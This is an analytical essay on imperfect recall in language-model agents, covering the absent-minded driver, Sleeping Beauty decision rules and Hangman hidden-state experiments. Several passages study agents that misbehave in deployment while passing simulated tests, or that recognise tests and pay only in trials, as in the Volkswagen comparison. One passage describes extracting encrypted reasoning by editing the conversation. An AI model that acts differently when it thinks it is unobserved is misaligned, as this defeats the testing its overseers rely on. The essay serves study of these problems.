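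The paper discusses a related error about the past, which it calls *auto-suggestive delusion*. A model that is unsure who wrote a paper may guess "Maxwell", then read its own guess as evidence that Maxwell wrote it, because people who write such a sentence usually know. Retraining reduced this error in a game about opening a padlock, where the gap between the model's expected chance of success and the true chance fell from 1.39 to 0.18 on the paper's measure. An agent can make the same error with its own notes. If it guesses in Monday's call that the supplier accepts returns and writes this down, it may read the note as fact in Thursday's call and change its plan to suit.

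Douglas and colleagues left full-scale language models for later work. The closest measurements since then concern *self-conditioning*, in which mistakes in a model's context make further mistakes more likely. It is as if the model had inferred that it was continuing the work of someone careless. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) studied this effect in long, simple tasks. Asking models to check their own work did not fully remove it. According to *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), which reviews these results, self-conditioning appeared in Qwen3 models of every size tested, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, but disappeared when the models reasoned at length before answering. This would fit the theory if their reasoning mode came from training on their own outputs, but the extra reasoning might also help by itself.

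*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* tested models that kept a running count, writing it down and reading it back at every step. Inserting blocks of other text harmed the count far more than the work within each step. Similarly, a long tool result that arrives between a promise and its due date could damage the agent's record of its progress more than its handling of the next task.

Shortening the visible history reduces self-conditioning, in which a model makes more errors after seeing its own earlier ones. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Gemma 3 12B worked accurately for longer when its context held only the most recent turns, because it saw fewer of its past errors. This works only if the task doesn't depend on earlier turns. If an agent made a promise to a supplier on Monday, that promise would be among the first things dropped from its context.

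## Choosing without recall of earlier choices

When a promise drops out of an agent's context, the remaining context may be identical to one the agent has already responded to. For example, a program might prompt a model to approve a payment, crash before recording the answer, and then send exactly the same context again. The model cannot distinguish the second call from the first because its weights and context are the same, so it draws both answers from the same distribution.

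Game theorists describe choosing without recall using *information sets*, which are groups of decision points that the chooser can't tell apart. Her policy must give each action the same probability at every point in a set. She has *imperfect recall* if at some point she lacks information she held earlier, such as what she did. If she can pass through the same information set twice in one run, she is also *absentminded*. Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), in *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, mention an older reading of such problems in which the chooser is an organization. Its many agents share the same interests but act on common instructions because they communicate poorly. That description fits calls to a single language model well.

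### The absent-minded driver

Piccione and Rubinstein's main example is a man in a bar planning his drive home. His home is at the second exit, and getting there is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0. If he passes both exits, he ends up at a motel, worth 1. The exits look alike, and when he reaches one he can't remember whether he has already passed another.

If he cannot randomize, he plans to continue, which earns 1, rather than exit, which earns 0. But when he reaches an exit, he reasons that this plan takes him past both exits, so he is equally likely to be at either. Exiting now seems to be worth ½ × 0 + ½ × 4 = 2, which is more than the 1 he would earn by continuing to the motel. He wants to abandon his plan even though his preferences haven't changed and he always knew he would reach an exit. If he then realizes that the same argument would have made him leave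 at the first exit, he must conclude that this is the first exit and that he should continue after all.

He can do better by randomizing. If he continues with probability *p* at each exit, the plan is worth

V(*p*) = (1 − *p*) × 0 + *p*(1 − *p*) × 4 + *p*² × 1 = 4*p* − 3*p*²

The slope of this curve is 4 − 6*p*, so the best plan has *p* = 2/3 and is worth 4/3. Tossing a fair coin at each exit is worth 1.25.

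Piccione and Rubinstein argue that the reversal survives randomization. A driver who follows the best plan reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so at an exit he gives probability 0.6 to being at the first. If he now picks a new *p* for this exit and any later one, he expects

0.6 × (4*p* − 3*p*²) + 0.4 × (4 − 3*p*)

This is highest at *p* = 1/3, where it equals 1.8, compared with 1.6 if he keeps to the plan. But a driver who continues with probability 1/3 at every exit earns only 1 on average.

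### Controlling one exit at a time

Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry replied in *The Absent-Minded Driver* that there is no paradox, and that the considerations at the bar and on the road differ but do not conflict. On their approach, the driver controls only what he does at the exit in front of him. He takes his behavior at the other exit as given, because he will decide again there or already has. Fox, MacDermott and colleagues (2023) also adopt this approach in *On Imperfect Recall in Multi-Agent Influence Diagrams*.

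Suppose he continues with probability *p* at the other exit. He always reaches the first exit and reaches the second with probability *p*, so he weights the two possibilities by 1 and *p*:

Exit now: 1 × 0 + *p* × 4 = 4*p*

Continue now: 1 × [4(1 − *p*) + *p*] + *p* × 1 = 4 − 2*p*

At *p* = 2/3 both totals are 8/3, or 1.6 after dividing by the total weight of 5/3. He is indifferent between exiting and continuing, so he has no reason to change his plan. At any lower *p* he would rather continue, and at any higher *p* he would rather exit. Piccione and Rubinstein got a different answer because they let the driver reset his behavior at the later exit too. They also describe a version in which the driver acts as a collection of separate selves, and the best plan in that version is dynamically consistent.

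The driver's expected payoff rises from 1.33 at the bar to 1.6 at an exit, although he has learned nothing. *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) isolates this effect with a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two exits. Before the trip, the chance that the car passes both exits is 1/4. Now suppose a passenger notices an exit but doesn't know which one it is. If he weights each exit by the probability of reaching it, 1 for the first and 1/2 for the second, the chance becomes 1/3. It is higher because longer trips contain more exits to notice and so get more weight. The increase is therefore not evidence that the plan should change.

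Other critics reject the problem's setup. Gilboa (1997), in *A Comment on the Absent-Minded Driver Paradox*, argues that a properly modelled decision problem never puts two points on the same path into one information set. Milano and Perea offer a resolution in which the driver first considers at which exits he might be absentminded. The indifference calculation is enough here because it shows whether a call that reasons afresh has any incentive to depart from the best policy.

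An indifferent driver has no reason to continue exactly two times in three. A language model can continue at that rate by sampling, if its weights encode the right probabilities. But at temperature zero, where it always gives its most probable output, the same model will continue at both exits and earn 1.

### A trial run as a first exit

The pump sale has the same structure if the supplier ships only after a successful trial run. Suppose the pump is worth 1,500 dollars to the factory and costs 1,000, and that the model reads the same delivery notice in the trial as after a real delivery. If the trial run refuses to pay, no pump arrives and the factory gets 0. If the trial run pays and the real one refuses, the factory gets a free pump, worth 1,500. If both pay, it gains 500. Continuing on the highway corresponds to paying, and a model that pays with probability *q* earns the factory

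*q*(1 − *q*) × 1,500 + *q*² × 500 = 1,500*q* − 1,000*q*²

The policy's value peaks at 562.50 dollars when *q* = 0.75, compared with 500 for always paying. Under the ex ante optimal policy, the model therefore fails to pay as promised after a quarter of deliveries. The supplier can prevent this by running two trials and shipping only if the model pays in both. The policy is then worth *q*²(1,500 − 1,000*q*), which increases up to *q* = 1, so the factory does best with a model that always pays.

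*Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies tests of this kind for AI systems. In its simplest example, an agent earns 10 by misbehaving in deployment and 1 by behaving well. A tester simulates the agent with probability 4/5, up to twice, and deploys it only if it behaves well each time. If the tester decides separately on each simulation, an agent that always misbehaves earns 2 on average, since it is deployed only when there is no test, and an agent that always behaves well earns 1. The agent's best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, which earns about 2.43 on average. The possibility of a test improves the agent's conduct in deployment because the agent can't tell deployment from a test.

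### Beliefs that fit each decision theory

The driver needed a rule for how likely he was to be at each exit. Philosophers disagree about which rule is right, and they usually debate it using the Sleeping Beauty problem. A fair coin determines whether Beauty wakes once (heads) or twice (tails), and she can't remember any earlier awakening. She must decide, when she wakes, how likely it is that the coin landed heads. *Thirders* say 1/3, because only a third of expected awakenings follow heads. *Halfers* say 1/2, because she was certain to wake at least once either way, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking.

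Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, define general versions of both rules. *Generalized thirding* gives the probability of being at a particular point *h* as

P(reaching *h*) / expected number of visits to the information set

*Generalized double halving* gives probabilities to whole paths. The probability of being on the path to outcome *z* is

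P(*z*) / P(reaching the information set at least once)

For a driver who continues past each exit with probability *p* = 2/3, thirding assigns probability 0.6 to being at the first exit and 0.4 to being at the second. Under double halving, the chances of ending up in the disastrous area (1/3), at home (2/9) or at the motel (4/9) are the same as they were at the bar, because every trip reaches an exit.

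He also needs an assumption about whether changing his act now means changing it at his other visits to the same information set. Under CDT he assumes that the change affects only the present visit, and under EDT he assumes that he makes the same change at every visit. A policy is an *equilibrium* for a given decision theory and set of beliefs if an agent following it never wants to change at any information set it reaches.

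Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer showed, building on Piccione and Rubinstein, that the ex ante optimal policy is always an equilibrium for CDT with generalized thirding and for EDT with generalized double halving. Exchanging the beliefs breaks the guarantee, as the driver's case shows:

| Pairing | Equilibrium chance of continuing | Value judged at the bar |
|---|---|---|
| CDT with thirding | 0.67 | 1.33 |
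| EDT with double halving | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| EDT with thirding | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| CDT with halving | 0.74 | 1.32 |

The halfer in the last row divides each trip's probability evenly among its exits. EDT with thirding counts the longer trips twice, because it gives them more probability for their extra exit and then credits the choice at each exit with the whole trip's payoff. The losses are small here but can easily be larger. In a game from *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* (2017), Left pays 5 on heads and Right pays 2 at each of the two awakenings on tails. Before the toss, Left is worth 2.5 and Right is worth 2. On waking, an evidential thirder values Left at 5/3 and Right at 8/3, and chooses Right.

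In another of its games, Left is worth 2 beforehand and Right is worth 4/3, yet an evidential halfer chooses Right. Answering one half in Sleeping Beauty therefore doesn't guarantee the best policy, because the choice also depends on the exact rule the agent uses in other cases.

These results suggest a way for a causal decision theorist to reach the ex ante optimum in Newcomb's problem. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, start from the idea that an agent facing a predictor might be the predictor's simulation. If she assigns this a probability of one half, taking one box causes a gain of 1,000,000 if she is the simulation and a loss of 1,000 if she is not, so it is worth 499,500 more on average than taking both. For a language model in a supplier's trial run, the idea needs no philosophical argument, because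 the trial run is another call with the same weights.

Cooper and colleagues extend the method to looser kinds of dependence. In one example, Dorothea has a twin who cooperates with probability 1/6 + 2*p*² − (4/3)*p*³ when Dorothea cooperates with probability *p*. The twin behaves as if she ran three simulations of Dorothea, copied the majority's choice five times in six, and did the opposite otherwise. She makes this choice twice, which amounts to six simulations, so thirding gives Dorothea a one in seven chance of being the real Dorothea. A more general version of thirding works whenever the dependence is smooth. But if the dependence jumps, there are cases in which no reasonable theory of self-locating belief combined with CDT always permits the ex ante optimum. A supplier who ships only when the model's probability of paying reaches some threshold would create such a jump.

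### Equilibria that fall short of the best policy

An agent can follow its decision theory at every call and still have a poor overall policy. Suppose one call files a document in the left-hand or right-hand folder, and a later call must guess which. A correct guess is worth 2 if the document is in the right-hand folder and 1 if it is in the left-hand folder, and a wrong guess is worth nothing. Always using the left-hand folder is an equilibrium, because neither call gains by switching alone. Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2024) give a game with these payoffs in *Imperfect-Recall Games* and note that replacing the 2 with a larger number can make the shortfall from always using the left-hand folder arbitrarily large.

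EDT and CDT agree in this example because the calls have different contexts. When the same context recurs, CDT can accept policies that EDT rejects. On a longer highway, a driver earns 6 if he continues twice and then exits, and nothing otherwise. If his policy is always to exit, he must be at the first exit. Continuing once would only take him to the second, where he would exit and earn nothing, so CDT accepts this policy. EDT rejects it because tossing a coin at every exit would earn him 0.75 on average. The best policy, continuing with probability 2/3 at each exit, would earn him 0.89.

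Every ex ante optimal policy is an equilibrium for EDT with double halving, and every such equilibrium is also one for CDT with thirding, but neither statement holds in reverse. The original driver's calculation shows why more policies are equilibria for CDT. His gain from continuing instead of exiting was 4 − 6*p*, which is the slope of V. In general, the value that CDT with thirding gives an act, multiplied by the expected number of visits, equals the rate at which the policy's ex ante value changes as that act becomes slightly more probable. A CDT equilibrium is therefore a policy that no small adjustment improves to first order. It may be the best policy, or only a local maximum or a stationary point.

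The tested agent described earlier has such a lesser peak at always misbehaving. From there, making good behavior slightly more likely lowers its expected payoff, because it loses more in untested deployments than it gains by passing tests. Behaving well more often raises its payoff only once it already behaves well more than about 2% of the time. A method that makes small improvements from below that point ends at a policy worth 2 and never reaches the one worth 2.43.

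Reinforcement learning on the payoff of the whole trip also follows this slope, so it would push the driver towards *p* = 2/3. In the Kimi experiment, reinforcement learning pushed copies towards defection because each copy received its own score. The driver's two visits share one payoff, so crediting his act at each exit with the result of the whole trip moves *p* in the right direction.

### How hard the policies are to find

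With perfect recall, a planner can find the best policy by working backwards from the end of a task, in time that grows manageably with the size of the decision tree. This method fails under imperfect recall, because the best act at one point depends on what the agent does at other points it can't tell apart or can't remember. The ex ante value is then a polynomial in the policy's probabilities, such as 4*p* − 3*p*² for the driver, and Tewolde and colleagues show that any such polynomial can arise from some decision problem. Finding the best policy is therefore as hard as maximizing polynomials in general.

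For a single chooser, Tewolde and colleagues summarize the difficulty of each task when a very precise approximate answer will do:

| Task | Complexity |
|---|---|
| Decide whether any policy reaches a given value | NP-complete |
| Find an equilibrium for EDT with double halving | PLS-complete, for a fixed number of acts per information set |
| Find an equilibrium for CDT with thirding | CLS-complete |

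Every known general method for solving NP-complete problems can become impractically slow as the problem grows. PLS covers problems that step-by-step local improvement can solve, though possibly after a huge number of steps. CLS is a subclass of PLS, probably strictly easier, in which the improvement moves through a continuous space. At moderate precision, CDT equilibria can be computed efficiently. EDT equilibria can too when the number of acts is fixed, but probably not in general. Finding the best policy is not easy even at moderate precision.

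The contrast is starker in games with several players. In *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018) prove that every finite game has at least one equilibrium between players' separate selves, in a form corresponding to CDT. Under EDT, an equilibrium may not exist, and deciding whether one does is harder than solving NP-complete problems, on standard assumptions. Tewolde and colleagues ask whether this makes causal reasoning more suitable for agents with limited computing power. Ease of computation is an advantage, but it is a weak reason to favor causal reasoning when the equilibrium an agent finds can be arbitrarily worse than the best policy.

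Tewolde and colleagues (2026) illustrate these limits in practice with a benchmark of 61 problems, some with decision trees of more than 20 million nodes. The benchmark includes simulated tests, random problems, and searches under privacy rules. In these searches, an agent looks for suitable candidates, such as blood donors, and must forget everyone it finds unsuitable. One version resembles Battleship played by someone who remembers her hits but not her misses.

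Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, finished on only 28% of the problems. It failed on simulation problems with more than about 100,000 nodes and on the other problems with more than about 20,000. Methods that look only for CDT equilibria handled much larger problems. *Regret matching* performed best overall. It keeps a running total of how much better each act would have done than the current mixture, then plays acts in proportion to their positive totals. One variant converged on 90% of the problems and matched the best value found by any method on 70%. Ordinary gradient ascent converged on 72% and matched the best value on 44%, while a tuned adaptive gradient method converged on 98% and matched it on 61%.

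The faster methods matched Gurobi in the reported cases where it established the best value, but these were small problems. On a random problem with 42,000 nodes, Gurobi found a policy worth 0.69 without finishing, while regret matching reached 0.65 and gradient ascent 0.55. The paper also constructs a problem on which its gradient and regret-matching methods all settle on a policy arbitrarily worse than the best one. The experiments used explicit decision trees and no language models, so they show how a designer who knows the whole problem might compute a policy, but not that a model can find one by reasoning within a call.

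### Keeping one draw or drawing anew

A chooser can randomize in two ways. With a *behavioral* policy, she makes a new draw at each decision point. With a *mixed* policy, she draws a complete deterministic plan before she starts and keeps to it. Harold Kuhn showed in 1953 that the difference matters when recall is imperfect. With perfect recall, either policy can reproduce the other's behavior, because she can remember her earlier acts and adjust each new draw to fit them.

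Suppose two calls to a model must return the same answer, left or right, and neither has access to the other's output. If each call uses a separate fair coin toss, the answers match half the time. More generally, if each call independently returns left with probability *p*, the answers match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². They always match if both calls follow a fixed rule such as "always say left", or if both use the result of the same coin toss.

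The fixed rule seems to make the coin unnecessary, until somebody else is trying to guess the answer. In a game that Tewolde and colleagues describe, a footballer chooses a side before the whistle and again as she kicks, having forgotten her first choice. She can score only if the two choices agree, and she does so if the goalkeeper dives the other way. Her chances of scoring against a goalkeeper who knows her policy are:

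| Policy | Chance of scoring |
|---|---|
| Always left | 0 |
| A fresh fair coin for each choice | 1/4 |
| One fair coin, kept for both choices | 1/2 |

An agent can be both consistent and unpredictable only if it makes a random choice once and keeps the result, which requires memory. For that reason, Tewolde and colleagues exclude such policies, called mixed policies, from their analysis. A model that picks the secret word in Hangman has the same problem, because each later call needs the word that an earlier call picked.

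The absent-minded driver, by contrast, does better with a fresh random draw at each exit than with a single coin toss in the bar. If he keeps the result of one toss, he either leaves at the first exit or continues past both, so he can't average more than 1. Fresh draws give him a chance of continuing at the first exit and leaving at the second, though the two look the same, and can raise his average payoff to 4/3. Piccione and Rubinstein, following a result of Isbell's, prove that this benefit requires absentmindedness. If a single chooser never passes through the same information set twice in one run, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any behavioral one.

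With ordinary sampling, a language-model agent makes a new random choice on each call. To keep the same random choice throughout a task, the agent's program can generate a random number at the start and include it in every context, but this works only if the model uses the number in the same way each time. At temperature zero, identical contexts should produce identical answers, which is useful when calls must match but a problem when they should differ.

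### Where deployed agents differ from the driver

Piccione and Rubinstein don't allow their driver any external memory device, but most deployed agents have one. If the program adds "you have already passed one exit" to the second context, the two points no longer belong to the same information set, and a policy that continues when the note is absent and exits when it is present earns the full 4. A conversation history or a step count can also distinguish the two points, as can a timestamp if the model can infer from it that an earlier call took place.

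Labels can help even if they don't indicate order. Suppose the program marks one call A and the other B, and a coin toss decides which comes first. A policy that exits at A and continues at B earns 4 when B comes first and 0 when A does, for an average of 2. This works only if the program guarantees that one call is marked A and the other B. If each call instead gets an independent random request number, the policy can use the numbers only as it would use coin tosses, and its best value is again 4/3. Such numbers would still let a model at temperature zero randomize.

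A model may fail to distinguish two situations even when their texts differ. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that a driver might picture every junction perfectly and still be unable to infer that he is at the seventeenth. Similarly, a model might read a timestamp without working out what it implies. A change of wording that should make no difference may also alter the model's answer, so it can behave differently in contexts that the theory would treat as equivalent.

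In Fox and colleagues' terms, agents that work from shortened histories are more often forgetful than absentminded. A forgetful agent has lost an earlier observation or the result of an earlier choice, while an absentminded one can't tell whether it has already chosen. For example, a summary might say that the agent has agreed a price with the supplier but leave out the price. On the next call, the agent can tell that it has already made the agreement, so the disagreement between CDT and EDT over repeated visits disappears. But the agent can still break the agreement by offering a different price.

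True absentmindedness seems most likely in automatic retries, copies of a model that work in parallel on the same prompt, and tests designed to look like real use. The results of such tests depend on how hard it is for the model to tell them from real use. Tewolde and colleagues compare a test that an agent can recognize to the Volkswagen emissions scandal of 2015, in which software in some diesel cars detected when they were being tested. If the supplier's mock notice carries an order number that the factory never issued, a model could learn to pay in trials and refuse after delivery.

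The driver also knows the whole map, the payoffs and his own probability of continuing, but Thursday's call usually includes none of the corresponding information. The model can't calculate thirding probabilities without the number of times the program will call it with the same context, and it can't directly observe how often it pays. A developer can measure both by running the system and counting, so she can work out which policy is best much more easily than the model can in any single call.

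## Why a choice that must stay hidden is lost between turns

In Hangman, the host thinks of a word and draws one blank for each letter. The player guesses letters, and the host fills in each one wherever it occurs. A language model can host this game fluently without having any word. *LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2025 game with Google's Gemini 3, whose chat app shows a summary of its reasoning. Gemini settled on "GALAXY" and drew six blanks. When the player asked whether there was an A, Gemini's new reasoning gave the word as "JUNGLE", and it answered that there was no A.

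Baldelli and colleagues attribute the switch to the chat interface, which they say discards the model's reasoning after each turn. A *turn* is everything an agent does in response to one message from the user, and it can take several calls. The call that handled the letter A could use only six blanks and a question, and "JUNGLE" fitted them as well as "GALAXY" did.

GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also answered the question about the letter A. All three models then said they had no stored word, but the researchers had asked a leading question, so Gemini's reasoning is better evidence than those answers. *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* describes the general problem that, if a model claims to have a number in mind and denies that it is 4, an observer can't tell whether it is lying or has no number.

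An ordinary promise can stay in the transcript, but writing a hidden choice there would reveal it. The factory's agent faces this problem if it decides on Monday the most it will pay for a pump and then bargains with the supplier over several messages. If it picks a new maximum on each call, it may turn down 1,100 dollars in the morning and accept 1,200 in the afternoon.

### The theorem with two words

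Baldelli and colleagues argue that no agent can avoid this if it sees only the public conversation. Let *x*ₜ be the user's message in turn *t* and *y*ₜ the agent's reply, and let *H*ₜ be the public history, meaning all the messages and replies up to and including turn *t*. They define a *public-only chat agent* as a policy π that draws each reply from

π(· | *H*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ)

In the tasks they study, the agent first privately chooses a secret *s* from a set *D*, such as the words in a dictionary. A fixed rule R(*s*, *H*ₜ₋₁, *x*ₜ) then gives the correct reply to each message. They consider two requirements:

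- *Hidden-state consistency*: there is some fixed secret *s* in *D* for which every reply follows the rule.
- *Public underdetermination*: until the rules of the game single out the secret, at least two members of *D* remain compatible with the public history.

Their theorem states that no public-only chat agent can guarantee both. Gemini's two words are enough to show the proof. After the opening turn, the history contains six blanks, which fit both "GALAXY" and "JUNGLE". The player asks about the letter A. If the secret is "GALAXY", the rule requires the agent to reply with the board \_ A \_ A \_ \_ with probability 1. If the secret is "JUNGLE", the agent must answer with probability 1 that there is no A. But the agent reads the same text in both cases, so it has the same distribution over replies, which can't put probability 1 on two different answers.

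Randomizing the answer doesn't help. If the agent says the word has no A with probability *q*, it is wrong with probability *q* when the secret is "GALAXY" and at least 1 − *q* when the secret is "JUNGLE". These error rates add up to at least 1, so the agent is wrong at least half the time for one of the words.

### Agents that the proof does not cover

Suppose that whenever a conversation opens with a request to play Hangman, a model's weights cause every call to derive the word "planet" from that request and answer accordingly. This is a public-only agent because its replies depend only on the conversation. All its replies fit one word, so it meets the consistency requirement. If the player guesses E, the board becomes \_ \_ \_ \_ E \_, which also fits "ticket" and "market", so the history still leaves the word open. The agent meets both requirements, so the theorem as stated is false.

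The proof fails for this agent because it treats every word that fits the history as a possible secret, including "ticket", which is never this agent's secret. The proof does establish that no public-only agent can answer correctly for every secret compatible with the history. This matters when the secret could have been different after the same conversation, as when an earlier call drew it at random and kept no record. The best a later call can then do is give the reply most likely to be correct. If 70% of the words that the earlier call might have drawn contain no A, answering that the word has no A will be right 70% of the time.

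The task definition requires only that the agent choose its secret "privately". If this means that any word in *D* could be the secret, the theorem holds but covers only secrets that the conversation doesn't determine, such as freshly drawn ones. A fixed policy can keep a hidden choice if that choice is a function of what every later call can read.

An agent can meet both requirements without choosing a word. It can answer each guess in any way that leaves at least one dictionary word possible, then name one of the remaining words at the end. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) uses the game of twenty questions to describe dialogue agents in roughly these terms. It suggests that the agent never commits to an object but in effect keeps a set of possible ones, and generates the object it reveals on the spot. If that final answer is regenerated, the agent will sometimes name a different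 object that fits the same answers.

A single game can't expose such an agent if it keeps its answers consistent. In *Multi-Turn Puzzles* (2025), a benchmark of interactive reasoning, a model hosts twenty questions and loses as soon as one of its answers contradicts the earlier ones. For example, it loses if it says no when the user guesses the only word still possible. A model that kept track of the remaining words could win every time without ever picking one.

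An improvising host differs from an honest one in how it would have answered questions that nobody asked. A host that hasn't chosen a word can keep rejecting the player's letters as long as some word still fits its answers, which makes the game much harder to win. Likewise, a maximum price that changes to suit each offer is useless to the factory, even if the final transcript looks consistent.

### What a fixed rule costs

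The "planet" agent is consistent, but it doesn't pick a new word at random for each game, so a player who has finished one game knows the word in the next. The word could vary with the opening message, but the player writes that message and could reuse it to get the same word.

The word is also available to anyone who can run the model. If the agent is certain to answer consistently, its reply to every possible question is already fixed. A player can paste the transcript into separate sessions, ask about a different letter in each, and piece together the word without losing a life in the real game. Similarly, a supplier could find the factory's maximum price by trying a different offer in each copy of the conversation. A public-only agent that keeps a choice perfectly therefore can't hide it from anyone who can run the agent on the same text.

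Hidden instructions would stop the supplier from making an exact copy. If those instructions also contained a fixed random number, the model could use it to derive a new word for each game, as long as every call derived the word in the same way. The model would no longer be a public-only agent, but it would need only one line of unchanging private text and no updatable memory.

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* mentions that the agent could also record its object in the visible dialogue in an encoded form. This permits a fresh draw, but if the model can decode the record using only its weights, so can another copy of the model. Gemini offered to print a hash of its word, a code that would almost certainly differ if the word changed. The player could use the hash to check the word at the end. However, on its next call the model could recover the word only by hashing likely words until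 one matched, and a player with a dictionary could do the same.

### Forking the conversation

To test whether a model playing Hangman had settled on a word, Baldelli and colleagues had a simple program play against it for four turns, favoring common letters. They then copied the conversation and continued each copy differently. In one copy, the program asked the model to reveal its word. In each of the others, it asked a yes-or-no question about whether the word was a particular candidate. The five candidates were the revealed word and four others chosen to fit the board and the letters already ruled out. A run counted as self-consistent if the model confirmed the revealed word, rejected the other four, and had not leaked its word earlier.

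The same researchers ran a medical version, in which the model plays a patient with a hidden condition and a trainee doctor asks about symptoms. They tested two sizes each of GPT-OSS and Qwen3, with 50 runs for every combination of agent, model and task. The ranges below cover the four models:

| What each call could read besides the public conversation | Hangman | Medical task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2–12% | 2–26% |
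| Memories retrieved by one of four existing systems | 0–14% | 0–50% |
| All the model's earlier reasoning | 82–98% | 16–82% |
| A private note that the model could overwrite when it chose | 12–78% | 14–50% |
| A private note that a separate step overwrote every turn | 76–100% | 18–96% |

A model with no secret word might say yes to each plausible candidate with the same probability *a*, independently in each copy. It would then pass with probability *a*(1 − *a*)⁴, which peaks at 8.2% when *a* is one fifth. With only 50 runs per condition, the plain models' Hangman scores are consistent with this kind of guessing.

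The retrieval systems did no better on Hangman because they stored what appeared in the conversation. One of them, Mem0, recorded that the user wanted to guess the letter H and had asked for an existing English word. It had no record of the secret word, which had appeared only in the discarded reasoning.

The successful private notes were short, typically under 100 tokens, while retained reasoning took up about ten times as much space. In the most successful design, a separate call ran every turn, before the reasoning disappeared. It read the old note, the dialogue, the latest reasoning and the reply, then wrote a new note. Qwen3 32B scored 92% on Hangman when the program made this update automatic, but 12% when the model had to decide whether to save anything. With automatic updates, GPT-OSS 20B, the smallest model, scored 76% when it rewrote the whole note and 30% when it had to patch parts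 of it.

The models failed in different ways when they had no record of the secret. In Hangman, GPT-OSS 120B often confirmed several words as the secret. In the medical task, both GPT-OSS models tended to reject every condition, including the one they had revealed in another copy of the conversation. In other runs, the model denied the word it had revealed and confirmed a different one. For a medical trainee, a simulated patient this inconsistent is worse than a model that refuses to play, because the symptoms may never have belonged to a single disease.

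A model with private memory can still reveal the secret. Qwen3 32B scored only 16% on the medical task with its full reasoning and 18% with the automatically overwritten note, and it often named the condition in the public conversation. Baldelli and colleagues think this probably comes from training that rewards openness and helpfulness, but they didn't test that explanation.

Some medical scores are too high to come from independent guessing. GPT-OSS 120B reached 26% with no private memory and 50% with Mem0, as high as with the private note it managed itself. This may be because the model kept returning to the same condition, since it strongly favored sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, when asked to reveal a diagnosis. A call that reaches the same diagnosis again can confirm it without remembering it. The model would then partly resemble the agent that always arrives at "planet", the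 word GPT-OSS 120B revealed most often in Hangman.

But having a favorite word wasn't enough to make the plain models consistent at Hangman. The experiment sampled at a temperature of 0.3, and even temperature zero would fix the word only for a fixed prompt. Later calls have different prompts because they include the board and the guesses. A developer could get around this by rerunning the opening message alone at temperature zero every turn and giving the resulting word to the call that answers. This won't work with Claude Opus 5.5 and several other recent Claude models, which reject requests that change the temperature from its default, according to Anthropic's developer guide *Thinking*.

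The forking test shows convincingly that a short private note can preserve a hidden choice, but small differences between methods mean little. For example, GPT-OSS 120B with retained reasoning scored 82% on Hangman in the main experiment, but 94–100% when the researchers repeated the test with forks after two, four, six and eight turns. The self-consistency score also doesn't measure whether the model's answers about individual letters fit the word it reveals.

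### Which interfaces keep the reasoning

The claim that chat interfaces discard reasoning between turns fairly described many products in 2025, but whether it holds now depends on the model. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models receive their reasoning from earlier turns by default, while its older models receive only reasoning from the current turn. Developers can choose either behavior on models that support both. Anthropic's newer models keep reasoning from all earlier turns, but Claude Sonnet 4.5, which played Hangman in the 2025 test, keeps only reasoning from the current turn.

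Most of these systems preserve a model's reasoning more readily after a tool call than after a new message from the user. A model that calls a tool is still in the middle of its turn, and usually gets its reasoning back with the tool's result. A diagram from Fireworks AI, which hosts models for developers, shows reasoning carrying over between the steps of one turn and starting fresh in the next.

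| Models | Between tool calls in one turn | From one turn to the next |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI models before GPT-5.6 | Kept | Dropped by default |
| GPT-5.6 family | Kept | Kept by default |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier | Kept | Dropped |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and later; all Fable and Mythos models | Kept | Kept |
| Gemini 3 | Kept; the program must return it | Kept if the program returns it |

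Even when reasoning is kept, it reaches a later call only if it is included in that call's context. OpenAI explains that the developer's program must either send the reasoning back with the new message or have the provider store the conversation. The major providers encrypt the reasoning before returning it. Google's *Thought signatures* describes the encrypted text that a program receives from Gemini and should return unchanged. Gemini 3 had this mechanism in 2025, but its chat app still lost "GALAXY". An API that can carry reasoning forward therefore doesn't guarantee that an app built on the same model will do so, or that the model will use the reasoning.

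Encrypted reasoning works like the encoded record in the visible dialogue, except that the provider holds the key. The factory's program can store the block containing the agent's maximum price but can't read it. A supplier who copies the visible messages into his own session doesn't get the block, so his copies won't reveal the price.

The encryption has not always protected the reasoning. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a notice to customers, explains that a user could edit the conversation before a block of reasoning and get Claude to print the block's contents. On several recent models, Anthropic now checks that the earlier messages, instructions and tools are unchanged. If they have changed, it rejects the request or, if the developer prefers, removes the affected reasoning. The check applies to all accounts on the newest Fable and Mythos models, but only to newer accounts on the others.

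Because of these protections, summarizing a conversation or switching models can erase a hidden choice. When a conversation grows too long, Anthropic's *preserved thinking* guide for developers recommends replacing it with a summary and continuing from there without any of the old reasoning. A secret word then survives only if the summary includes it. OpenAI lets models reuse reasoning only within one family, and switching from Claude Fable 5.1 to Claude Opus 5.5 drops the earlier reasoning, even if the program switches automatically.

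The factory's agent may therefore keep a maximum price secret through dozens of tool calls during a long task, as long as the task stays within one turn. But if the supplier's reply on Thursday starts a new conversation, the new call includes neither the old messages nor the reasoning attached to them. The agent could then get the maximum only from a private note written during Monday's call.

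## Whether models keep promises they can still read

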